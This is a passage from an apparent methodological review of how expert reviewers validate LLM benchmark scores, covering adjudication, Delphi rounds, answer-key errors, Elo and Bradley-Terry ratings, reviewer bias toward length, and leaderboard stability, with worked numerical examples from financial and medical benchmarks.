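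Two financial experts reviewed 60 of the sessions without knowing which agent was which. They labelled errors in the simulated investor's messages and scored 30 sessions on four criteria that an LLM judge had also scored. Each expert worked alone before the two discussed their disagreements. Agreement (kappa) was 0.93 between the two experts and 0.87 between the LLM judge and the experts.

The experts saw the automatic grades only after this, and then decided what had caused each failure. They attributed 53 sessions to the agent, four to the automatic evaluator and three to the simulated investor. The experts had not seen the judge's grades when they scored, so anchoring can't explain the 0.87. It could have affected the count of 53, because by then they had read the evaluator's reasons for failing each session.

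Discussion is most useful when one expert can show the other something specific, such as a price dated after the test period. It is less useful when the experts simply prefer different strategies, since the more senior or more stubborn person may win. The final labels don't show who changed their mind, so researchers should save the first verdicts and calculate agreement from those. Discussion takes several experts' time at once, so it is better suited to a small set of important cases or to working out what a criterion means.

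### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts exchange reasons without being influenced by rank. Each expert privately sends a verdict and a reason to a coordinator. The coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can then revise their verdicts. The process usually stops after a fixed number of rounds or when opinions stop changing.

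Suppose five valuation experts are deciding whether a 9% discount rate is acceptable for a small shipping company. In the first round, three accept it and two call it too low. One of the two mentions that the company has to refinance most of its debt next year. The others can respond to this without knowing whether it came from a famous professor or the most junior person on the panel.

Experts in a Delphi process may still move towards the group because they are tired or don't want to be the exception, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first. They also can't ask each other quick questions, so a misunderstanding may last a whole round. Five experts and three rounds require 15 judgements per question, far too many for a benchmark with thousands of answers. Delphi is more practical for decisions that affect the whole study, such as what a rubric should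 reward.

### Keeping every opinion

Researchers can also publish all the verdicts without choosing one as correct. Lin and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty, who argued in their 2015 work on CrowdTruth that disagreement between annotators can reflect real ambiguity or different interpretations. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani and colleagues made a similar case for subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech. They pointed out that a majority vote can label one sentence as hate speech and not another with similar content, even though the individual annotators were systematic. A literature review, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), adds that majority voting can silence minority groups, whose experience may lead them to judge a text differently.

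Lin and colleagues extend the argument to experts, whose disagreements can reflect real differences in professional judgement. For example, the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, and an average of their scores would describe a position that none of them held.

However, a small panel gives only a rough picture of opinion in a profession. If 90% of all experts would accept an answer, a random panel of three will split two to one in its favour 24% of the time. If the profession is evenly divided, three experts will be unanimous 25% of the time. A team that wants to describe the spread of opinion on an answer therefore needs many more than three experts.

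Choosing a decision rule in advance answers the main objection to keeping every expert's verdict, which is that someone eventually has to make a decision. A bank deciding whether to release a pension chatbot, for example, might block any kind of answer that one adviser in five considers dangerous, and use a simple majority for questions of tone. The resulting label records what the bank will do, and anyone who would set the threshold differently can still consult the individual verdicts.

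### How AgenticFinBench checked its scores

*AgenticFinBench* used three senior financial experts to check its automatic scoring of financial answers. Two of them judged each item independently, without knowing which model had produced the answer, and the remaining expert resolved any disagreement. They checked 2,955 decisions about whether an answer met a rubric criterion and thousands more about individual factual claims. Agreement between the two experts (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

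The benchmark also has a separate fact check. A program splits an answer into individual claims, and an AI auditor checks whether the agent's own searches and calculations support each one. The auditor also checks whether the claim is true, looking for outside evidence if necessary. A claim can pass one test and fail the other. For example, one agent reported that inflation had averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970, which matched some reading notes it had found on Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*. The book gives about 2.5%, and uses 3% as an assumption about the future.

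The experts also compared pairs of answers without seeing the automatic scores or fact-check results. On randomly chosen pairs, their final verdict matched the rubric score 67.8% of the time and the fact-checked score 73.3% of the time.

The difference was much larger in pairs where the fact check had reversed the order of the two answers. The experts agreed with the checked score in 66.1% of these pairs and with the unchecked score in 19.9%. They must have called the other 14% ties, since the two scores ranked the answers in opposite orders. This is good evidence that the fact check brings the scores closer to expert opinion. How errors are weighted also matters, because simply subtracting eight points for each invented claim matched the experts in only 54.7% of these pairs.

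### A trap in comparisons with adjudicated labels

The 73.3% is the automatic score's rate of agreement with the panel's final label. In the same study, two experts agreed with each other on 71% of pairs. Because these figures measure different kinds of agreement, they don't by themselves show that the score matched or slightly passed the experts.

The experts match the final label much more often than they match each other. In the 71% of cases where the first two agree, both match it automatically. In the other 29%, the third expert decides. If the third sides with each of them equally often, each gains another 14.5 points:

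71% + 29% / 2 = 85.5%

An automatic score that matches the label 73.3% of the time is below expert level by this measure. The same calculation applies to the study's other checks.

| What the experts judged | Experts agreed with each other | Average expert's match with the final label | Automatic evaluator's match with the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent's records support a claim | 93.1% | 96.6% | 92.3% |
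| Whether a claim is true | 90.3% | up to 95.2% | 91.6% |
| Whether an answer meets a positive criterion | 86.4% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Whether an answer triggers a negative criterion | 85.4% | 92.7% | 84.8% |
| Which answer is better | 71% | up to 85.5% | 73.3% |

The figures in the middle column follow from the agreement rates. They are marked "up to" where the experts had three options, because the third expert could then disagree with both of the others. On the rubric criteria, the evaluator's label differed from the final label about twice as often as the average expert's did.

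As in the InvestLM study, the experts' votes helped produce the label, so comparing the automatic score with their 85.5% is somewhat unfair. A better comparison would be with a new expert who had no vote. If all experts are interchangeable and choose only between A and B, a new expert would match the label between 71% and 77% of the time. The figure is 71% if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and 77% if every pair is equally contentious. The automatic score's 73.3% lies within this range, so it might match the label as often as a new expert would, but the study can't show that.

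Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the automatic score with each expert's verdicts from before adjudication. They can then compare the average of those figures directly with the 71%. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.87 in FinCosmos if Cao and colleagues compared the judge with grades that the experts had settled by discussion.

### When the answer is right and the expert is wrong

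Adjudication usually assumes that at least one of the experts is right. The best evidence that this assumption can fail comes from answer keys, because other people can recheck them years later. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine questions from six benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be difficult for AI. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed 98 of those physics questions on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 cases, the grading in four and the model in eight.

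One of the faulty answer keys gave −√2 for a question about the apparent angles between stars. The question asked for the ratio of two values of 1 − cos θ, which can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. The question's author had derived the right expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

Some of the 86 involved questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, rather than correct answers that the key had rejected. The physicists checked only the questions the model had failed, so they would have missed any where it made the same mistake as the key. They could also see the model's answers while deciding whether the key was wrong. But selecting failed questions doesn't fully explain the faults they found, because they also checked all 50 questions in another benchmark, on condensed matter theory, and found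 faults in 30.

Financial benchmarks have similar problems. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), which tests reasoning about financial documents, 80 of 600 questions needed corrections to the code that calculates the answer, often because of a wrong formula or a misplaced variable. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) describes incorrect answers and unsolvable questions in four public datasets. By contrast, *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 apparent model errors on the older FinQA benchmark and attributed only 7% to the question or its answer key.

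The share of apparent model errors that are really caused by errors in the answer key should rise as models improve. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, and a model never gives those same wrong answers. If the model solves 50 of the other 95 questions, it will appear to fail 50 in total, and 5 of those failures will be due to the key. If it solves 93, it will appear to fail 7, and 5 of those will be due to the key. Experts who review a strong model's apparent mistakes should therefore expect many of them to be errors in their own answer key.

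There is less direct evidence of experts rejecting correct answers during a live review. The veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues probably did so, because those who made a judgment before seeing the AI's rarely changed it to match, even though the AI was more accurate overall.

### Finding the experts' mistakes

One way to find suspicious answer keys is to look for questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics questions that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

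Models can also share a mistake, so their agreement only justifies a second look. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, used a trial run to pick out 462 questions for review. Experts corrected 112 and left the other 350 unchanged.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful check of a medical benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions, including 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve tested models had solved. It didn't see the models' answers, and had to choose its own before rating the answer key. A second reviewer then had to try to defend the key, and an objection counted only if this reviewer rejected the key too. 125 of the 136 objections met this test.

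Among the questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 objections to the answer keys survived, of which 39 were about ambiguity and 15 about an equally good alternative answer. Only four keys were wrong and two were outdated. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed their ranking. Because the check relied on models throughout, it could have let through mistakes that medical models tend to share, so clinicians still need to review the results.

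Preventing such errors is easier than finding them later. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians had to write out a full solution to each question they submitted, and several discovered that their original answer was wrong. Financial experts could likewise write out the calculation behind a valuation before using it to mark anyone else's.

### A procedure for disputed answers

Experts in live reviews need to be able to overturn bad answers, but their own judgments also need checking. UCFE's override rule lets experts replace a verdict that contradicts their expertise, but it includes no check on whether they are right. The procedure below adds one. For example, an answer might state that an exchange-traded fund called BITQ tracks an index, and a reviewer might reject it because they remember the fund's managers picking the stocks themselves.

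1. **Record the objection.** The reviewer writes down the verdict and the reason before learning what anyone else thinks.
2. **Name the disputed claim.** "This answer misunderstands the fund" is too vague to check. The reviewer should identify the exact statement, in this case that BITQ tracks an index.
3. **Check a primary source.** Someone looks up the fund's prospectus for the period the answer covers. According to *AgenticFinBench*, the prospectus describes passive index tracking, so the reviewer is wrong. (One of the tested agents had made the same mistake.) The inflation figure from the reading notes shows why a summary by someone else isn't enough.
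4. **Let a second expert decide blind.** This expert sees the question, the answer, the claim and the relevant passage, but not the model's name or the first verdict. Mixing in some undisputed claims keeps the expert from assuming that somebody has objected to every claim.
5. **Report both verdicts.** The published data should include the original judgement, the final one and the source. Readers can then see how often experts were wrong and whether the corrections changed the ranking.

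The team should also put a random sample of accepted answers through the last three steps. If it rechecks only the rejected ones, corrections can only raise the models' scores, and errors the reviewers missed will stay in the results.

The second expert is still needed after the source check, because a source may be accurate but irrelevant. A prospectus can confirm that a fund tracks an index without showing that it suits a retired client. For simple facts, the source may be enough. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, two annotators separately answered 46 questions about company reports, and the team resolved their disagreements by rereading the relevant pages.

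### When no source can settle the matter

*AgenticFinBench* treats a claim as false only if evidence contradicts it. If the auditor can neither confirm nor refute a claim, it marks the claim "unverified", which carries no penalty. For example, one answer put the yield on core commercial property at 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high. Most of the sources gave higher figures, but some deals for the best buildings were close to 5%, so the auditor marked the range "unverified".

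In other cases, experts disagree because the question is ambiguous. The researchers who compared open-weight models asked for a company's "key financials", a term with no accepted definition. They reviewed 40 of these questions again to reduce the ambiguity. Naming the figures in the question, such as revenue and net profit, would avoid the dispute.

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Two advisers can accept the same forecast and the same facts about a 60-year-old client, but disagree about how much risk the client should take. A third adviser can break the tie, but can't show that either made a mistake. The researchers should record the answer as disputed and publish both arguments.

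Researchers can still check whether unresolved disagreements affect the ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on 52 questions, loses on 40, and the experts can't settle the other eight. Even if B won all eight, A would still lead 52 to 48. But if A had won 47 and B 45, the eight disputed questions could put either model first, so the researchers should not name a winner.

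## How reviewers' errors and preferences change model rankings

The simplest way to rank models is by win rate, which is a model's wins plus half its ties, divided by its total number of comparisons. Win rates are fair only if the models face similar opponents, because a mediocre model compared mostly with weak ones can win more often than a good model compared with strong ones. Elo scores account for the strength of each opponent.

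### The Elo update and its memory

In UCFE, Yang and colleagues started every model at 1,000 and updated both models' ratings after each comparison:

- expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))
- new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. *K*, the step size, was 4. When two models rated 1,000 meet, the winner rises to 1,002 and the loser falls to 998. When the eventual leader, at 1,157, meets the last-placed model, at 814, the leader gains only half a point for a win but drops 3.5 points for a loss.

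A gap between two ratings corresponds to a win rate *p*:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

UCFE's leader finished 39 points above GPT-4o, so it should beat GPT-4o about 56% of the time.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose models A and B each win 50 of 100 comparisons with each other. If A wins the first 50 and B the last 50, A finishes about 65 points behind B at UCFE's step size, and the reverse order puts A about 65 points ahead. Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but a language model normally stays the same throughout an evaluation.

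With a step of 4 and evenly matched opponents, a result loses half its influence on a model's rating after about 120 further comparisons. UCFE's models averaged more than 5,000 comparisons each, so their final ratings mostly reflect the last few hundred. If the comparisons ran task by task, the last tasks counted most. Even if the order were random, the gap between two equally good models would keep drifting. Its standard deviation would be about 26 points at a step of 4 and 75 at a step of 32, both much larger than the 1.2 points between UCFE's top two models.

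The published win counts also fit the ratings poorly. Llama-3.1-8B won 3,294 comparisons and GPT-4o won 3,040, yet Llama was rated 71 points lower. GPT-4o may have had more ties, fewer comparisons or harder opponents, but the order of the comparisons could also explain the mismatch.

When there are few comparisons, a small step creates the opposite problem and keeps ratings close to their starting value. UCFE's experts reviewed 150 results across 55 possible pairs of models, an average of fewer than three per pair, and each model appears about 27 times. A model that started at 1,000 and won all 27 comparisons would reach only about 1,050. Each model's average result has a sampling error of roughly 9 percentage points, equivalent to more than 60 Elo points, so the expert ratings behind UCFE's correlation of 0.78 are rough.

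In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and reshuffled them to test how their order affected the models' Elo ratings. The ratings were stable when one model won 60% of the time, but when the win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering often put the worse model ahead, particularly if each comparison could change the ratings by a large amount. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings.

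### Using all the verdicts at once

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem of order. It gives each model a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the whole set of verdicts most likely. With these strengths, each model's expected number of wins across its comparisons equals its actual number of wins. The order of the verdicts doesn't affect the result. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that an Elo update is one small step towards this solution, based on a single comparison. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 puts them on the Elo scale, so many "Elo" leaderboards now contain Bradley-Terry ratings.

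Ties need an extra rule because the basic ranking model has only wins and losses. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Dropping ties is simpler, but makes a narrow lead look larger. A language model that wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50 has a win rate of 55% if ties count as half wins and 60% if they are dropped.

The rating method changed Gemini 1.5 Flash's rank on *MedArena*, where the model won only 20% of its few comparisons by clinicians. Its Elo score, also with a step of 4, was 979, eighth of ten models, while its Bradley-Terry rating was 810, the lowest. The 95% interval was about 33 points wide for Elo and 375 for Bradley-Terry. The Elo interval was narrow because the score had barely moved from its starting value of 1,000. The clinicians' votes provided little evidence of the model's exact strength.

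Bradley-Terry gives each model a single score. If A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, it can only rate the three about equal. This could happen in finance if one model is strong on tax, another on valuation and a third on regulation. Separate rankings for each subject would then be more useful.

### Random mistakes shrink the gaps

Suppose reviewers pick the better answer with probability *q*, and their mistakes have nothing to do with which model wrote it. A model that truly wins a share *p* of comparisons then appears to win

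observed win rate = 0.5 + (2*q* − 1)(*p* − 0.5)

If the stronger model's answer is better in 70% of comparisons (*p* = 0.70) and reviewers identify the better answer 85% of the time (*q* = 0.85), they will prefer the stronger model's answer with probability 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.64. Their errors shrink the measured Elo gap from about 147 points to 100. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead, a study would need about 98 judgements from these reviewers, compared with 47 from perfect ones.

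An accuracy of 85% is plausible for experts. Two such reviewers making independent mistakes would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, close to the 71% agreement in GDPval.

As long as *q*, the probability that a reviewer picks the better answer, is above one half and the same for every model, random mistakes don't change the expected order. With few judgements, the observed order can still be wrong by chance. A large number of careless votes can also distort the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

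### Shared mistakes can reverse the order

Suppose model X gives the better answer in 55 of 100 comparisons with model Y. In 20 of those 55, X's answer is correct but contradicts common practice, perhaps because it applies a tax rule that changed recently. If experts reject 80% of these 20 answers and judge everything else correctly, 16 wins become losses and X's observed win rate falls to 39%. X then trails by 78 Elo points when it should lead by 35. The order would reverse if experts rejected more than a quarter of the 20.

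Adding reviewers who share the same belief does not help, and majority voting can make the results worse. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of rejecting one of these answers, a panel of three rejects it by majority vote 89.6% of the time. The table compares this with the earlier example of random mistakes.

| Reviewers per comparison, with a majority vote | Random mistakes (true win rate 70%) | Shared belief (X's true win rate 55%) |
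|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 67.6% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 36.2% |

If the same 16 answers mislead every expert, adding experts leaves X's figure at 39%. More comparisons don't correct the figure either. With 1,000, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 42%, which excludes the true value of 55%.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) looked for a systematic gap between preference and safety in 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received negative harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

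These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Comparing each vote with the same clinician's scores for the two answers is more reliable, and suggests a smaller problem. Clinicians preferred the answer they had scored lower for harmlessness in only 4.0% of comparisons, and the one they had scored lower for accuracy in 2.1%. In another 42%, the two answers had equal harmlessness scores, so something else must have decided the vote. Preference therefore seldom contradicted the clinicians' own view of safety, but often carried no information about it. Neither the votes nor the scores would reveal a false belief that the clinicians shared, because the clinicians supplied both.

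### How secure is first place?

A confidence interval shows how much a ranking might change with a different sample of verdicts. Researchers usually calculate it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and refits the ratings. They should resample by reviewer, keeping each person's verdicts together, because those verdicts share that person's habits. If 20 reviewers each compare the same two models 50 times, and personal preferences account for 5% of the variation in their verdicts, the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Researchers should also resample by question, since an odd question can affect the verdict of everyone who sees it.

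Another test is to search for the smallest change that would alter the result. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and found that removing two was enough to change the leader. In both, GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also found that reversing three votes in this dataset would change the leader. Meeting a stricter test, in which the new order had to hold with non-overlapping confidence intervals, took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

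The researchers' search for the most influential votes shows that the top two models were nearly tied, so naming one of them the best was misleading. It does not mean that two careless voters would probably change the result, because the researchers chose those votes after seeing all of them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing up to 30 votes at random barely moved the ranking.

The ranking in MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons by expert annotators, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top. They suggest that expert annotators and carefully designed questions may explain this. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the ranking harder to change. Rankings based on LLM judges' votes on MT-Bench were also fairly robust, since changing the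 top model required removing 1.67% of the votes.

### Stable but sensitive to length

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of an expert ranking in several ways. In the study, 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 blinded comparisons of research proposals written by 24 AI systems. These were 14 language models and 10 versions of AI research agents, which run a model through several rounds of drafting and criticism. All the systems worked from the same titles and abstracts for each task. The researchers compared proposals on topics within their stated expertise, judging novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality.

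Experts agreed with each other on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. (The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement.) If their mistakes were independent, the 56.8% agreement rate would imply that each expert picked the better proposal about 68% of the time. A model that wrote the better proposal in 70% of comparisons would then appear to win only 57% of them.

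The overall ranking was still very stable. Chen and colleagues refitted it 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, and the rank correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.980. When they left out one of the eight research areas at a time, it averaged 0.998. This is possible because each system took part in more than 400 comparisons, enough for much of the random error to average out, and because the systems differed greatly, with scores from 675 to 1,294.

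Two rankings can be highly correlated even if they put different systems first. Among 24 systems, swapping first and second place lowers the rank correlation by only 0.001. GPT-5.1 led the runner-up, an agent called AI-Researcher built on DeepSeek V3.2, by 17 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52%. The ranking can reliably separate strong systems from weak ones without showing which of these two is better.

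A stable ranking can also be biased. If every expert prefers longer proposals, any half of the panel will prefer them too, and leaving out one research area won't remove the preference. In the earlier example, any random half of the reviewers would probably rank X below Y. Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular reviewers and questions, but it can't reveal errors that all the samples share.

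To test for the influence of length, Chen and colleagues added it to the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *b* × (log *L*_A − log *L*_B)))

*L* is the proposal's length and *b* measures how strongly length is associated with winning. If *b* were 0.5, a proposal twice as long as an equally good rival would win 59% of the time. With this adjustment, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.836 for overall quality, and between 0.75 and 0.88 across the five qualities. Adjusting for length changed the overall ranking more than leaving out half the experts did. Systems typically moved by about four places, compared with between one and two.

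### What to do about length and format

The adjusted ranking may not be correct, because the extra text in longer proposals can be useful. Length was most strongly linked to specificity, which the experts judged by the amount of concrete technical detail, and longer proposals would naturally contain more of it.

*MedArena* adjusted its ratings for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. The adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the originals, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped from first place to third. Bold text was associated with winning, while length made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the other features. Bold text may have swayed doctors, or it may have helped them find details such as the dose.

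Replacing human reviewers with LLM judges does not remove the preference for longer answers. Physicians tended to favour longer answers to the Real-POCQi questions. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used LLMs to rank answers to the same questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after controlling for which model wrote it.

An experiment can separate length from quality better than a statistical adjustment can. JudgmentBench, for example, rewrote the weaker answer to be longer. If such an experiment isn't feasible, researchers should publish the rankings from before and after adjusting for length. The evidence that a model is the best is stronger if it leads both rankings than if it leads only one.

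### Careless and strict reviewers

Careless reviewers can reverse the ranking of two models if they judge one more often than the other. Suppose model X truly beats a common opponent 65% of the time and model Y beats it 60% of the time. If the reviewers judging X are right in 75% of comparisons, X appears to win 57.5%. If the reviewers judging Y are right in 95%, Y appears to win 59%. The solution is balanced assignment, in which every reviewer sees each pair of models about equally often and in both orders. This is easy to arrange when every reviewer can judge every question. But in a specialised benchmark, tax lawyers see the tax questions and traders see the trading questions, so researchers can only balance the models within each specialty.

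Severity mostly cancels out in pairwise comparisons. For scores, researchers can estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied to people and language models rating hate speech. For the quality of answers, it becomes

log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = answer's quality − criterion's difficulty − reviewer's severity − threshold for *k*

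If an average reviewer choosing between a 3 and a 4 is equally likely to give either, a reviewer whose severity is one unit higher would choose the 4 only 27% of the time. After fitting the statistical model, researchers can calculate a "fair average", the score an answer would get from a reviewer of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for language learners' essays. The method requires reviewers to be linked by answers they have both scored, either directly or through other reviewers. If only one person scores a language model's answers, researchers can't tell whether low scores come from a strict reviewer or a bad model.

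The standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that a reviewer is equally strict about everything. The psychiatrist who was strictest about an AI stating its limits but most lenient about harm is a clear exception. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls the assumption potentially unrealistic and also warns that severity can change as a reviewer works. Researchers can estimate a separate severity for each reviewer on each criterion, but this requires more ratings.

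The Rasch model can also reveal problems that agreement statistics miss. On a question about whether comments called for violence, nine language models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. Yet Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds between the answer options were out of order, so a higher option did not consistently require a more violent comment. They recommend merging options when this happens. These corrections would not help model X, because the Rasch model measures each reviewer's severity relative to the other reviewers. If all of them reject a correct answer, the Rasch model estimates that the answer is bad.

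### Giving some reviewers more weight

A more ambitious remedy is to let better reviewers count for more. In am-ELO, Liu and colleagues give each reviewer *r* a weight *w* inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that *r* prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−*w*(*s*_A − *s*_B))

A reviewer who usually prefers the higher-rated model gets a large weight, one who votes at random gets a weight near zero, and one who reliably prefers the lower-rated model gets a negative weight. The program estimates the weights and ratings together. In simulations with disruptive reviewers, this method cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo.

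The method works well against people who click at random, but it assumes that the majority is right. Suppose one in five experts knows about the new tax rule and accepts X's answers. Their votes conflict with the overall ranking, so their weights fall, and X drops further behind. The researchers also suggest excluding reviewers with low weights, which could remove the only people who know the rule. It would be safer to base the weights on answers the team has independently checked for correctness, though a reviewer who does well on those may still be wrong about other subjects.

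### Ranking with and without the disputed answers

The best way to find out whether rejected answers affect a ranking is to recalculate it without them. In the example of model X, experts rejected 16 of its correct answers, and X won 39 of 100 comparisons as judged. Leaving out the 16 gives 39 of 84, or 46%, so X still loses. Counting them as wins gives the true figure of 55%. Leaving out the disputed answers biases the result against X here, because it removes the questions on which X was better informed than the experts.

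Researchers should therefore calculate all three versions. If the order changes, as it does for X, they need to check the 16 answers against a primary source. The fact check in AgenticFinBench changed the result for some pairs of answers.

Elhassan and colleagues tried a version of this. They reversed every vote in which a clinician preferred one answer but had scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the ranking. Several models changed places. This corrects votes that contradict the clinician's own scores, but it would not help X, because experts who believe the old tax rule would also score X's answers as inaccurate.

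Comparisons in which experts reject both answers need different treatment from ordinary ties. Ideation Arena let experts choose "Both Bad", which the main ranking counted as a tie. As a check, Chen and colleagues added an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality and counted each "Both Bad" as a loss to it for both systems. The ranking for overall quality hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.999, because experts rarely chose the option. On average, they chose it in 0.4% of comparisons for the top six systems and 4.5% for the bottom six. For a bank or a hospital choosing a model, the rate of "Both Bad" verdicts may matter more than a few places in the ranking.
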